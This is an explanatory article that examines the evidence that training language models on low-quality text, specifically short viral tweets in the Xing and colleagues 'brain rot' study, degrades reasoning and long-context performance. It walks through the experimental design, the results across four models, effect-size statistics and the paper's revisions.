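# Training language models on low-quality text: the "brain rot" evidence

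## What low-quality training text is and how a model learns from it

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous collection of writing, most of it from the web, to produce text piece by piece. The web holds encyclopedias and laboratory reports, along with spam, clickbait and jokes. Developers have long tried to keep the worst of this text out of training because they believe a model gains little from it. The harder question here is whether poor text can do a model lasting harm. If it can, a model that already reasons well could lose some of that ability through further training on bad writing, and might not easily get it back.

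The popular name for this worry is "brain rot". According to Oxford University Press' *‘Brain rot’ named Oxford Word of the Year 2024* (2024), its first recorded use was in *Walden* (1854), where Henry David Thoreau complained that England was working to cure the potato rot while nobody tried to cure the "brain-rot". The phrase became Oxford's word of the year for 2024 after a public vote, and its frequency had risen 230% in a year. Oxford defines it as the "supposed deterioration" of a person's mental state from too much trivial or unchallenging material, and people now also use the term for the material itself. This double meaning is awkward for research because calling a text brain rot partly assumes that it does harm. An experiment therefore needs a way to identify poor text without referring to damage.

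*The truth about brain rot, according to science* (Hulick, 2026) still treated whether brain rot occurs in people as an open question. For language models, the phrase is an analogy. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) borrowed it for an experiment on viral Twitter posts, while acknowledging that a model has no biological neurons. A model instead has a large set of numbers that training changes.

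### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training compares that forecast with the token that actually follows. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write the loss over a passage of $T$ tokens as

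$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \hat{y}_t[w_{t+1}]$$

where $\hat{y}_t[w_{t+1}]$ is the probability that the model gave, after the first $t$ tokens, to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right token costs 0.69; a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent shifts all the network's weights (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them) a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

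A model can lower this number only by predicting the training text better. Suppose the words "you won't" occur 100 times in the corpus, followed by "believe" 70 times and "regret" 30 times. The average loss on those cases is $-0.7\log p(\text{believe}) - 0.3\log p(\text{regret})$, which is smallest when the model's probabilities are exactly 0.7 and 0.3. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calls these frequencies empirical next-token distributions and treats them as the target of pretraining. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true or worth reading. If the posts in a corpus state conclusions without arguments, training moves the model toward doing the same, because that is the accurate prediction.

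Developers apply this loss in stages, of which pretraining is the first and by far the largest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete run from the Allen Institute for AI. The run used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, then 100 billion tokens for "midtraining" on text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion more to teach the model to handle long inputs. The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Instruction tuning teaches it to do so with examples of requests and good answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out, but the dataset is much smaller and better. A last stage trains the model to favour answers that people prefer over answers they reject,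 and developers use it to make the model more helpful and less willing to assist with harm.

Continual pretraining takes a partly or fully trained model and resumes next-token training on new text. Developers use it to add a language or a specialist field such as law or medicine. The new text can have a considerable effect even when there is far less of it than the original text. Olmo 3's midtraining stage is less than 2% the size of its pretraining stage, yet the team designed it to improve particular skills. A small amount of bad text late in training could plausibly weaken some skills.

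### Why new training can undo old learning

A network has no separate compartment for each skill. The same weights serve many of them, so a change that improves the forecast of new text may spoil the forecast of old text. Call the loss on the old text $L_A$ and the loss on the new text $L_B$. One training step moves the weights $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla L_B(\theta)$, where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For a small step, the effect on the old loss is approximately

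$$L_A(\theta') - L_A(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_B(\theta)$$

When the two gradients point broadly the same way, the product is positive and the old loss falls along with the new one. When they point in opposing directions, the old loss rises, and nothing in the procedure lowers it again because the old text no longer appears in the batches. Researchers call a severe case catastrophic forgetting. They have described it since 1989, as *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) recounts, and have found it in image classifiers and reinforcement learning as well as in language models. A language model can lose general knowledge and reasoning ability after training on a narrow dataset, according to *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025). The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old data into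 the new. People who did not train the original model often cannot obtain the old data, so the method in the 2025 paper has the model generate the replay text itself.

Further training can cause forgetting even when the new text is good. Well-edited Korean prose, for example, can make a model worse at English. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports experiments that froze different parts of models of up to 1.4 billion parameters during further training. The forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new corpus. A token's output embedding is the list of numbers the model uses to compute how likely that token is to come next. If the same holds for larger models, a corpus of tweets could do harm partly because it lacks technical vocabulary, whatever the quality of the tweets.

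Researchers disagree about whether forgetting destroys a model's knowledge. In some cases, the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* cites work in which a different prompt restored a capability that seemed lost, and other work in which brief training on a few old examples did so. These cases are exceptions to the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that new updates overwrite the old structures, so that the knowledge is "destroyed" and only retraining can restore it. A single accuracy score is not enough to determine whether knowledge is lost or just unused.

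### Four ways to define quality

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that "high-quality" is not a well-defined term for pretraining data, and Jurafsky and Martin call quality subjective. In practice, researchers use a rule to decide which text counts as high-quality, and four kinds of rule are common.

Simple filtering rules measure surface features of a text. *AboutMe* (2024) examines 19 such checks from Gopher, an earlier language model from DeepMind. These checks remove a document if its length, word length, repetition, share of symbols or share of common English words falls outside set limits. They take little compute and anyone can inspect them, but they don't measure meaning.

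Another approach defines quality as similarity to a trusted reference collection. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, training a simple classifier on short word sequences. The classifier distinguished the preferred text, which came from books, Wikipedia and OpenWebText (a collection of web pages), from a random sample of the web with about 92% accuracy. A variant of this approach trains a small language model on the trusted text and keeps the documents that the model predicts well.

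A large language model can also rate documents against written criteria. Rating billions of documents would cost too much, so developers usually have the model label a sample and then train a small classifier to imitate the labels. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a French and English model, used this method with 500,000 documents, each labeled with one of three grades. The classifier rarely confused the extremes, grading 77 of 1,462 test documents labeled "low" as "high", but it was much less reliable on the middle grade.

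Engagement counts come from social media and don't depend on a post's wording. Xing and colleagues use a rule called M1, which classifies a post as junk if it has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The contrasting posts have more than 100 tokens and no likes, retweets, replies or quotes. The length criterion means M1 doesn't isolate engagement, since very short posts also tend to say less.

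Two invented posts show how far these definitions can part. The first has 48,000 likes:

> My grandmother read one page of the dictionary every night for sixty years. Inside the back cover she had written: start again.

The second has none:

> The county lab sampled the well water on Mill Lane on 3 March. It contained 41 mg/L of nitrate (limit 50), 0.002 mg/L of lead (limit 0.01), 0.001 mg/L of arsenic (limit 0.01) and 0.4 mg/L of fluoride (limit 1.5). Nitrate was 33 mg/L a year ago and 37 in September, and at that rate it will pass the limit next year. The other wells on the lane draw on the same layer, so their owners should test too.

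| Definition | Grandmother post | Well-water post |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | Clean on symbols and repetition, but fails a minimum length | Long enough, but may fail on symbols and repetition |
| Classifier trained on preferred text | Probably high, since it reads like a page from a book | Probably low, since half of it reads like a form |
| Rating by a language model | Probably junk: brief, with nothing to learn or check | Probably high: factual, sourced and reasoned |
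| Engagement counts (M1) | Junk | Control |

A real classifier might score either post differently, but it would quite likely rank the two in the opposite order from the engagement rule. A developer who relied on one method would then train on the post the other method would exclude.

Measures of quality are also only loosely related in real data. Xing and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.36 between a language model's ratings of tweets and the length and popularity that make up M1. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), the model-based scores of documents that a rule-based filter kept overlapped considerably with those of documents it removed. Classifiers also differ from one another. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares their rankings and finds that some are more sensitive to grammar and others to content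 or symbols.

Human judgement does not settle which text is low quality either. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several filters with human ratings of quality, then trained a model on the text each filter kept. The filter that agreed best with people worked by prompting a language model for its opinion. It scored about 82% on a measure of how reliably a filter ranks the documents people prefer above the rest, where 50% is chance, but the model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5% on a set of standard tests. Several simple classifiers produced models that scored above 31%, though none of those classifiers scored higher than about 73% on agreement with people. The text people think is good therefore differs at least partly from the text that makes a good model, and a finding about "low-quality text" is a finding about text selected by a particular rule.

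### Three claims and the comparisons they need

Discussions of brain rot in models tend to merge three claims that each need a separate comparison to test: that poor text teaches a model less than good text, that it damages abilities the model already has, and that this damage is hard to repair. Xing and colleagues combine the second and third claims when they hypothesize that junk text "induces lasting cognitive decline".

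Researchers show that poor text teaches less by training models from scratch on different text and holding everything else fixed. *DataComp-LM* compared filters this way, using one model size, one set of training settings, and a similar share of the same pool for each filter. A lower score means that the model learned less from its text, not that the text damaged it, because an untrained model has no abilities to lose.

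Showing that low-quality text damages a model requires starting with a capable model and measuring it before and after further training. It also requires a control model that receives the same amount of further training, by the same procedure, on contrasting text, because even clean fine-tuning can dramatically change a model's behaviour, including its safety, as Xing and colleagues point out. Suppose a model scores 70 at the start. If it scores 60 after training on junk text and 61 after training on the control text, forgetting explains nearly all of the fall, and the quality of the text hardly matters. If it scores 70 after junk and 75 after the control text, the junk did no damage, but the model learned less from it. Only a pattern like 55 after junk and 69 after the control text points to harm from the junk itself. Even then, the control text must be chosen carefully, because unusually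 good text can widen the gap.

Persistence is the hardest of the three to establish. A failed repair shows only that one method failed at one strength, so the experimenter has to try several methods and increase the strength of each until the gap closes or stops shrinking. The control model should go through the same repair, since repair training itself changes scores. Damage that is easy to prevent may still be hard to repair. In *A Deafening Silence*, one change to the optimiser's settings during training prevented between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight set-ups, while editing the affected embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5%. The experimenter also has to find out whether the ability is gone or only hidden, by varying the prompt and by retraining briefly on a few old examples. The model kept the ability if a few examples restore the score, and lost it if relearning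 takes about as much training as a model that never had it would need.

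## The Twitter experiment: design and main results

Xing and colleagues used Twitter posts to test whether low-quality text damages language models. They trained some copies of finished assistant models on junk posts and others on control posts, then gave every copy the same short round of instruction tuning. They tested all the copies on science questions, long texts, harmful requests and personality. How strongly the results support a claim of damage depends on what the two sets of posts contained and whether the losses appear in all the models or mainly in one or two.

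### The two sets of posts

The posts come from a public collection of tweets from 2021 to 2023 that includes each tweet's counts of likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Xing and colleagues describe a pool of one million posts. They removed posts that were not in English and posts containing emoji or other characters outside ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation.

M1, the engagement rule, labels posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 interactions as junk, and uses posts of over 100 tokens with no interactions as the control. Junk posts are unusual for their popularity rather than their length, since 30 tokens is the median length in this pool and 500 interactions is the 97th percentile. Control posts come from the longest 1% of tweets.

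Those long tweets may be unusual. An ordinary account could write at most 280 characters in these years, and English prose averages roughly four characters per token, so a full tweet would be about 70 tokens. A post that reaches 100 tokens probably contains many links, usernames, hashtags or numbers. M1's control set is therefore unlikely to consist of thoughtful short essays, though its tweets are certainly longer and less popular than the junk.

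Xing and colleagues combined length with popularity because they wanted posts that are easy to consume and that people did consume. They reason that popularity alone can reflect who wrote a post, since an influential account can make a badly written tweet popular, and that shortness alone does not show that anyone found the post engaging. The two properties are nearly unrelated in their data, with a correlation of 0.076 (on logarithmic scales) in the version of the paper submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

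The control rule produced 1.22 million tokens of text, and the researchers sampled junk posts up to the same total. The junk posts are shorter, at fewer than 30 tokens each, so the junk set contains at least 42,000 posts, while the control set contains at most about 12,000.

The junk figure seems inconsistent with the rest of the description. Only 3% of a million posts, or 30,000, lie above the 97th percentile of popularity, and even if each had 29 tokens, they would total just 870,000 tokens. Perhaps the pool was larger than a million (the collection is called "twitter100m_tweets"), the percentiles describe a different set of posts, or the junk set repeats posts. Repetition would affect the interpretation, because the junk model would then have trained on text that was less varied as well as shorter and more popular.

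For M2, the content rule, Xing and colleagues ignored the counts and prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort each post into junk or high-quality. Their prompt defines junk as conspiracy theories, exaggerated or unsupported claims, clickbait, spam, misinformation, and lifestyle posts that show off success or exotic holidays. It also includes "extremely brief content" without context, so length plays a part in M2, though much less strictly than in M1. High-quality posts are accurate and well sourced, teach something, or reason clearly within the limits of a tweet. They sampled 1.22 million tokens from each class.

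Three annotators labeled a sample of posts by the same criteria and settled their disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o-mini matched their verdict 76% of the time. The ICLR submission by Xing and colleagues reports 107 agreements in 141 posts, with the 34 disagreements split almost evenly between posts that only GPT-4o-mini labeled junk and posts that only the annotators did. Random labeling in the same proportions would produce about 53% agreement. The agreement is thus moderate, and human labelers would move a fair number of posts in each M2 set to the other.

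### Training and tests

Xing and colleagues used four models that had already been instruction-tuned: Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Thinking. The number before the "B" is how many billion weights the model has.

The first step was continual pretraining with the ordinary next-token loss. It adjusted all the weights, at a learning rate of 0.00001, over three passes through the 1.22 million tokens. That makes about 3.7 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 5.9 trillion used to pretrain Olmo 3. To vary the dose, the researchers kept the total number of tokens fixed and made junk 100%, 80%, 50%, 20% or 0% of the text.

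Next-token training on tweets can also make an assistant worse at following instructions, and a model that doesn't follow a question's format will fail it even if it could otherwise answer correctly. Xing and colleagues explain on their project page that they therefore tuned every model again after this training, to make the answer formats consistent. They used 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of requests and answers, again for three passes. They gave the base model, which had no training on tweets, the same tuning.

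This second step itself seems to have lowered performance. An appendix to the paper lists Llama 3 8B Instruct at 53.2% on the ARC-Challenge science test, apparently without the extra tuning. The "base" model in the main results, which is Meta's release plus that tuning, scores 47.5%. The comparison between junk and control is still valid because all the models went through the step.

Two of the tests measure ability. ARC, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 7,787 multiple-choice questions in grade-school science, divided into an easy set and a challenge set. Xing and colleagues ran the challenge questions both directly and with the added instruction "let's think step by step", which prompts the model to write out a chain of thought. The current version of their paper still has a mistake in its table of benchmarks, which describes ARC as "visual program-induction puzzles on grids". That description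 fits a different test, ARC-AGI, but the paper's citation, main text and scores all match the science questions.

RULER consists of 13 synthetic tasks on long inputs, which are 4,096 tokens each in this experiment. In the needle-in-a-haystack tasks, the model has to find facts planted in irrelevant text. In variable tracking, it has to find all the variables that hold a given value. In other tasks, it has to pick out the most common words or answer questions about a passage. Individual tweets in both the junk and control sets are far shorter than these inputs.

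Xing and colleagues also tested how often the models complied with harmful requests and how they scored on a personality inventory. Both sets of scores followed a less regular pattern than the ability scores.

### Results by dose in Llama 3 8B

The paper's best-known numbers come from Llama 3 8B, for which Xing and colleagues report the following percentages.

| Junk share | M1: ARC-Challenge, chain of thought | M1: RULER overall | M1: variable tracking | M2: ARC-Challenge, chain of thought | M2: RULER overall | M2: variable tracking |
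|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 22.4 | 67.7 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 60.7 | 77.6 | 92.9 | 98.0 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 59.4 | 77.3 | 93.0 | 99.4 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 93.4 | 99.2 |
| 0% (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 86.3 | 76.6 | 93.8 | 98.6 |
| Base model | 77.2 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 77.2 | 93.9 | 98.3 |

Under M1, the junk model scores 20 points below the base model on ARC-Challenge with chain of thought. The control model, trained on long, unpopular tweets, scores 5.1 points below the base model, so about a quarter of the junk model's loss also occurs with the control tweets. The remaining 14.9 points are the difference between the two kinds of tweet. On RULER, the junk model scores 22.9 points below the base model and 18.7 points below the control. These results are close to the pattern that would suggest harm from the junk text itself.

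Chance in the choice of questions cannot explain a gap this large. The challenge set has 1,172 test questions, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. However, chance variation in training has not been ruled out. The tables give one score for each condition, with no spread over repeated runs, and two runs on the same posts in a different order could differ by more than the standard error from the questions alone.

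Asking for a chain of thought made the loss larger. Without it, the control model scores 46.2% on the challenge questions and the junk model 41.6%, a gap of 4.6 points. Xing and colleagues write that the decline is "relatively smaller" when the model reasons explicitly, but in their results it is larger, both in points and as a share of the control score. Writing out its reasoning raises the control model's score by 25.9 points and the junk model's by only 15.6. Many of the junk model's wrong answers included no written reasoning, which limited how much it could benefit.

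The junk model's overall RULER score of 71% combines steep losses on a few tasks with little change on others. Variable tracking falls from 86.3% in the control model to 22.4% in the junk model, and finding several planted facts at once falls from 96.2% to 35.6%. The score for extracting frequent words only drops from 83.5% to 81.8%.

The results show a dose–response pattern, which usually strengthens a causal claim, but the decline is uneven. The model trained on 20% junk performs almost the same as the control model. The RULER score then drops by about ten points between 20% and 50% junk, stays level up to 80%, and drops by another eight between 80% and 100%. Variable tracking follows the same pattern, with a final drop of 38 points. On ARC, the decline gets steeper as the share of junk rises.

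Because the total stayed fixed, a larger dose of junk also meant a smaller dose of control text, and it is impossible to tell from the scores which change caused the decline. Each extra portion of short viral posts may do some damage. Alternatively, a modest portion of long posts may be enough to maintain long-text skills, much as replay protects old abilities, and performance collapses when that portion disappears. The sharp fall in variable tracking between 80% and 100% junk fits the second explanation better.

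M2 supports it more strongly. Llama trained on text that GPT-4o-mini classed as junk scored 8.9 points lower than the M2 control on ARC with chain of thought and 7.6 points lower on RULER. When a fifth of the posts, about 244,000 tokens, came from the high-quality class, Llama scored 77.6% on ARC, slightly above the control, and 92.9% on RULER, where almost nine-tenths of the loss disappeared. The high-quality text was in the mixture from the start, so it prevented the loss rather than repairing it.

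M2's control text also did less harm than M1's, leaving ARC and RULER scores within a point of the base model's, while M1's control text lowered them by four or five points. M1's junk text still did much more harm than M2's, whether compared with the base model or with the control text. Xing and colleagues suggest that long-text scores fell more under M1 because it separates the posts so sharply by length.

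### The other models

The headline figures do not carry over to every model. These are the M1 results for all four, again from Xing and colleagues.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, chain of thought: junk | Control | Base | RULER: junk | Control | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.2 | 72.1 | 77.2 | 71.0 | 89.7 | 93.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.5 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 31.4 | 37.3 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 67.0 | 76.8 |
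| Qwen3 4B | 86.4 | 87.7 | 89.9 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 95.0 |

Every junk model in the table scores below its control, which is some evidence that the junk posts do harm. But the size of the drop varies between models. Llama's loss on ARC is about three times that of Qwen2.5 7B, a model of nearly the same size trained on the same posts. Qwen3 4B loses only 1.3 points on ARC, which is within the noise expected from the test's questions, and 0.9 points on RULER. Anyone who had tested only Qwen3 4B would probably have concluded that viral tweets have little effect on a model's reasoning or its handling of long texts.

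Qwen2.5 7B gives the cleanest evidence of harm, though the effects are small. Its control model matches the base model on ARC, so the further training was harmless in itself, while the junk model scores 4.9 points below the control. The half-billion-parameter model lost 9.8 points on RULER with control posts and another 19.4 with junk. On one of the tests for a single planted fact, its score fell from 98.8% to 12.6%. It still scored 91.6% at 80% junk, so here too the collapse came when junk replaced the last portion of control text.

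Some of the differences between the junk and control models are small because of the tests. Without a chain of thought, the smallest model answers about 30% of the challenge questions correctly, whatever its training. Guessing among four options would yield 25%, so its score has almost no room to fall. RULER is too easy for Qwen3, which scores 100% or close to it on most of the 13 tasks. A harder version, with inputs longer than 4,096 tokens, might have separated its junk and control models.

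Qwen3's results on the easy ARC questions are stranger, because they depended much more on the rule used to select the posts (about 28 points) than on whether the posts were junk (a point or less). The base model scores 68.1%. After training on M1 posts, it scores 51.7% with junk and 52.3% with control text. After training on M2 posts, it scores 79.6% with junk and 80.6% with control text. A mixture with 20% M1 junk reached 61.7%, nine points above the pure M1 control. Junk in any ordinary sense doesn't explain these swings, and their size is a reason for caution about single scores elsewhere in the tables.

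Under M2, models other than Llama lost little. On ARC with chain of thought, Qwen2.5 7B lost 2.6 points, the smallest model 0.3 and Qwen3 0.7. On RULER, they lost 1.1, 3.1 and 0.1 points respectively. The claim that semantically poor tweets damage reasoning therefore rests mostly on results from one model, Llama, at one dose, because even Llama showed hardly any loss when a fifth of the text was good.

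Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 70B, a much larger version of their main model, on the M1 junk. Its score fell from 57.8% to 52.7% on the challenge questions and from 82.4% to 80.1% on the easy ones. They conclude that size alone does not protect a model. The 5.1-point drop on the challenge questions is nearly as large as the 8B model's 5.9-point drop from its base. However, they report no 70B model trained on control posts, so further training on any tweets may have caused part of the drop.

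### How large is the effect across models?

To combine the four models, Xing and colleagues use Hedges' $g$, a standard measure of the difference between two groups. It expresses the gap between the group means in units of the spread within the groups, with a correction for small samples:

$$g = \left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2-2)-1}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{control}}-\bar{x}_{\text{junk}}}{s_p}, \qquad s_p=\sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2+(n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}$$

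Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes, $s_1$ and $s_2$ the standard deviations within each group, and $s_p$ the pooled standard deviation. A $g$ of 1 means the group averages are one standard deviation apart. In their abstract, Xing and colleagues call the declines on reasoning and long texts "non-trivial" for both M1 and M2 because $g$ exceeds 0.3.

For example, on ARC-Challenge with chain of thought under M1, the four junk models score 57.2, 83.5, 31.4 and 86.4, with a mean of 64.6 and a standard deviation of 25.8. The four control models score 72.1, 88.4, 37.3 and 87.7, with a mean of 71.4 and a standard deviation of 23.9. Dividing the difference between the means, 6.75, by the pooled standard deviation, 24.9, gives 0.27. Multiplying this by 0.87, the correction factor for four models in each group, gives a $g$ of 0.24.

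The effect size $g$ is small mainly because its denominator, the spread in scores between models, is so large. The spread is 25 points because one model, with half a billion weights, can hardly do the test while another answers nearly nine in ten questions correctly, a difference unrelated to the tweets. Leaving out the smallest model barely changes the average fall (7.0 points instead of 6.75) but nearly doubles $g$, to 0.43, so $g$ is not a good guide to the effect of junk text.

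A paired comparison avoids the problem. Each junk model has a control model with the same origin, so the natural quantity is the fall within each pair: 14.9, 4.9, 5.9 and 1.3 points. The mean is 6.75 and the standard deviation of the four falls is 5.78. Dividing the mean by its standard error gives

$$t=\frac{6.75}{5.78/\sqrt{4}}\approx 2.3$$

with three degrees of freedom, and a two-sided $p$ of about 0.10. If junk and control posts had the same effect on average, a result at least this far from zero would turn up about one time in ten. By the usual standard of 0.05, four models are too few to establish the average effect on this test, even though all four moved in the same direction.

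The same two calculations on the paper's other ability scores produce a mixed picture.

| Test | Mean fall, M1 (points) | $g$, M1 | Paired $p$, M1 | Mean fall, M2 (points) | $g$, M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 4.4 | 0.30 | 0.045 | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.5 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| ARC-Challenge, chain of thought | 6.8 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 3.1 | 0.12 |
| RULER overall | 10.7 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 3.0 | 0.25 |

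RULER has the largest $g$ but the weakest paired result, because two models lost nearly 20 points and the other two lost fewer than four. One M1 comparison is narrowly significant at the 0.05 level, which is weak evidence given four tests. No M2 comparison is significant at that level. All the M2 values of $g$ are below 0.3, which contradicts the paper's claim.

The discrepancy may come from how Xing and colleagues calculated $g$, for which they give no formula. They describe the difference as standardised "over the variance caused by model choices" and adjusted for groups of four, which fits the calculation above. If they had divided by the spread of the paired falls instead, $g$ on ARC with chain of thought would be 0.85 under M1, and every M1 and M2 comparison in the table would exceed 0.5. That would support the threshold, but it doesn't match their description. They also compute 90%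 intervals by resampling the four models a thousand times, but this cannot make up for the small number of models, three of which come from the same developer.

Llama's losses are still real, and a fall of 15 or 19 points in one model needs an explanation regardless of the average across the four models. But we can't tell from the statistics whether a fifth model, chosen without knowing the results, would behave like Llama or like Qwen3.

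### What changed since the first version

The paper was first titled *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*. In the ICLR submission, which has the early text, Xing and colleagues describe the experiments as a way to "causally isolate data quality" and conclude that data quality "is a causal driver of LLM capability decay". The current version adds the subtitle *A Pilot Study on Twitter/X*, and its narrower wording suits the evidence better. In its abstract, Xing and colleagues say only that social effects of data "could be a causal driver" of decay in continual pretraining, and they leave open whether text from other platforms would have similar effects.

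In the current version, they also corrected the corpus date from 2010 to 2021–2023 and changed the fourth model listed from Qwen3 4B Instruct to Qwen3 4B Thinking. The most important change is to the M1 control set, where posts could originally have up to 500 interactions but now must have none. Both versions give 1.22 million tokens as the most control text available, which is odd because the new rule should admit fewer posts.

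The scores changed along with the rule. Xing and colleagues' project page still shows the earlier table for Llama, in which the M1 control model scores 74.9% on ARC-Challenge with chain of thought. That score is now 72.1%. The score for pure junk is 57.2% in both versions, so the gap has shrunk from 17.7 points to 14.9.

Scores for the mixtures changed much more. With half junk and half control text, variable tracking fell from 94.1% in the earlier table to 59.4% in the current one, and overall RULER fell from 86.1% to 80.0%. The junk rule was the same both times. If the control rule explains the change, then how quickly a model declines as the share of junk rises depends heavily on the rest of the text. Otherwise, single training runs are even less stable than the Qwen3 scores suggest.

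Readers can easily pick up the older description from an October 2026 article published by Texas A&M, the university of several of the researchers. Texas A&M Stories' *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026) reports that the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling had accepted the paper, but it still gives 2010 as the date of the tweets, 500 or fewer interactions as the control rule, and Qwen3 4B Instruct as the fourth model.

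## What caused the losses in the Twitter experiment

After training on short viral tweets, Llama 3 8B scored 20 points lower on science questions answered with a chain of thought and 23 points lower on long texts. The junk posts differ from the control posts in several ways, and any further training on plain text could weaken a finished assistant. Xing and colleagues ran extra experiments that separate some of the possible causes. They ran nearly all of these on Llama 3 8B, the model whose scores fell most, so the explanations may not apply to models whose scores hardly fell.

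### What the wrong answers look like

Xing and colleagues sorted Llama's wrong answers on ARC-Challenge into five categories. In "no thinking", the model answers without reasoning. In "no plan", it reasons but doesn't first break the problem into steps. In "skipping steps in plan", it sets out steps but doesn't complete them. Xing and colleagues call these three categories thought-skipping. The other two are "wrong logic", where the plan itself is flawed, and "factual error", where the model makes a false claim about the subject.

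GPT-4o-mini assigned the categories by judging whether each response contained reasoning, whether it contained an outline with numbered steps, whether it left out a planned step, and whether it contained errors of fact or logic. The prompt illustrates a skipped step with a response whose outline includes identifying some candidates and then comparing their weights, but which names hydrogen and carbon and answers B without comparing anything. The test for a plan is strict, since a sound argument without numbered steps would count as having none. Xing and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's quality labels for tweets against human annotators, but they report no such check for these labels.

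The paper's main text gives the share of the M1 junk model's wrong answers that had no reasoning as 84%, but an appendix gives it as 74.8% of 501 wrong answers. The Decoder's *Junk data from X makes large language models lose reasoning skills* gave 84% when it covered the first version of the paper, so the appendix figure is probably newer. Overlapping categories can't explain the difference, because a response with no reasoning doesn't qualify for any other category. GPT-4o-mini may have labeled about 46 answers differently the second time.

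According to the main text, answering without reasoning accounts for over 70% of failures in every model compared, including the control. A step all the models shared, perhaps the tuning on Alpaca, may have encouraged it, and junk training then made it more frequent. The control model got about 327 questions wrong, at least 229 of them with no reasoning, while the junk model got 501 wrong, about 421 of them with no reasoning by the 84% figure. That leaves at most 98 wrong answers with some reasoning for the control and about 80 for the junk model. On these numbers, the whole increase in errors consists of answers with no reasoning. In their ICLR submission, Xing and colleagues wrote that thought-skipping explained "most of the error growth", a phrase missing from the current abstract.

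But an answer that was wrong without reasoning might have been wrong with reasoning too. A comparison in the appendix suggests this happened often. Xing and colleagues trained another Llama on short posts of any popularity and classified its failures in the same way. The figures below are their percentages converted into numbers of answers.

| Category | Short posts, any popularity | Short and popular posts (M1 junk) |
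|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 120 | 375 |
| No plan | 144 | 53 |
| Skipping steps in plan | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong logic | 2 | 8 |
| Factual error | 134 | 59 |
| All failures | 402 | 501 |

The M1 model has 255 more failures without reasoning than the short-post model, but only 99 more failures overall, because it has fewer failures with some reasoning (126 against 282). Many questions that the short-post model reasoned about and got wrong are probably ones that the M1 model got wrong without reasoning. A model that skips reasoning in a smaller share of its failures is not always more accurate. Failures without reasoning make up just 29.8% of the short-post model's failures, far below the control model's share, but the short-post model answers fewer questions correctly (65.7% against 72.1%).

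Xing and colleagues take the difference between 29.8% and 74.8% as evidence that short text alone doesn't produce the full effect, and they seem to be right about the form of the answers. But they report categories only for failures. To learn how many correct answers the model lost by skipping its reasoning, they would also need to know how often it skips its reasoning and still gets the question right.

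Some of the losses can't come from thought-skipping. The junk model trails the control by 4.6 points on the same science questions when the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning. It also does much worse on RULER, whose tasks, as Xing and colleagues note, mostly require following instructions and finding information in a text.

### Length against popularity

M1 junk posts are both short and popular. Xing and colleagues separated the two properties by training one pair of models on posts chosen only by M1's length limits and another pair on posts chosen only by its popularity limits.

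On ARC-Challenge with chain of thought, the model trained on popular posts scored 16.6 points below its control, and the model trained on short posts scored 10.0 points below its own. On RULER, the model trained on short posts had the larger gap, at 16.9 points compared with 13.7. The abstract calls popularity "a better indicator" of brain rot than length, but that is true only on ARC-Challenge.

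The popularity result is surprising because the training text doesn't include the number of likes a post received. Popular posts must therefore differ in wording or subject from posts that nobody engaged with. The two groups don't differ much in length. Popular posts make up 2.84% of the posts in the collection and 2.86% of the tokens, so they are of average length. Posts with no engagement make up 42.7% of the posts and 39.0% of the tokens, so they are about 9% shorter than average. The popular posts were slightly longer than the posts in their control and still did more harm, which is the best evidence in the paper that something other than brevity matters.

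The cause of the losses is still unknown. Large accounts may write about different subjects than small ones, or in a more polished and less informative way. Xing and colleagues found that M1 junk posts are more negative in tone than the control posts and use "I" and "me" more often, but they connect those differences to the personality scores and don't claim to have shown a cause.

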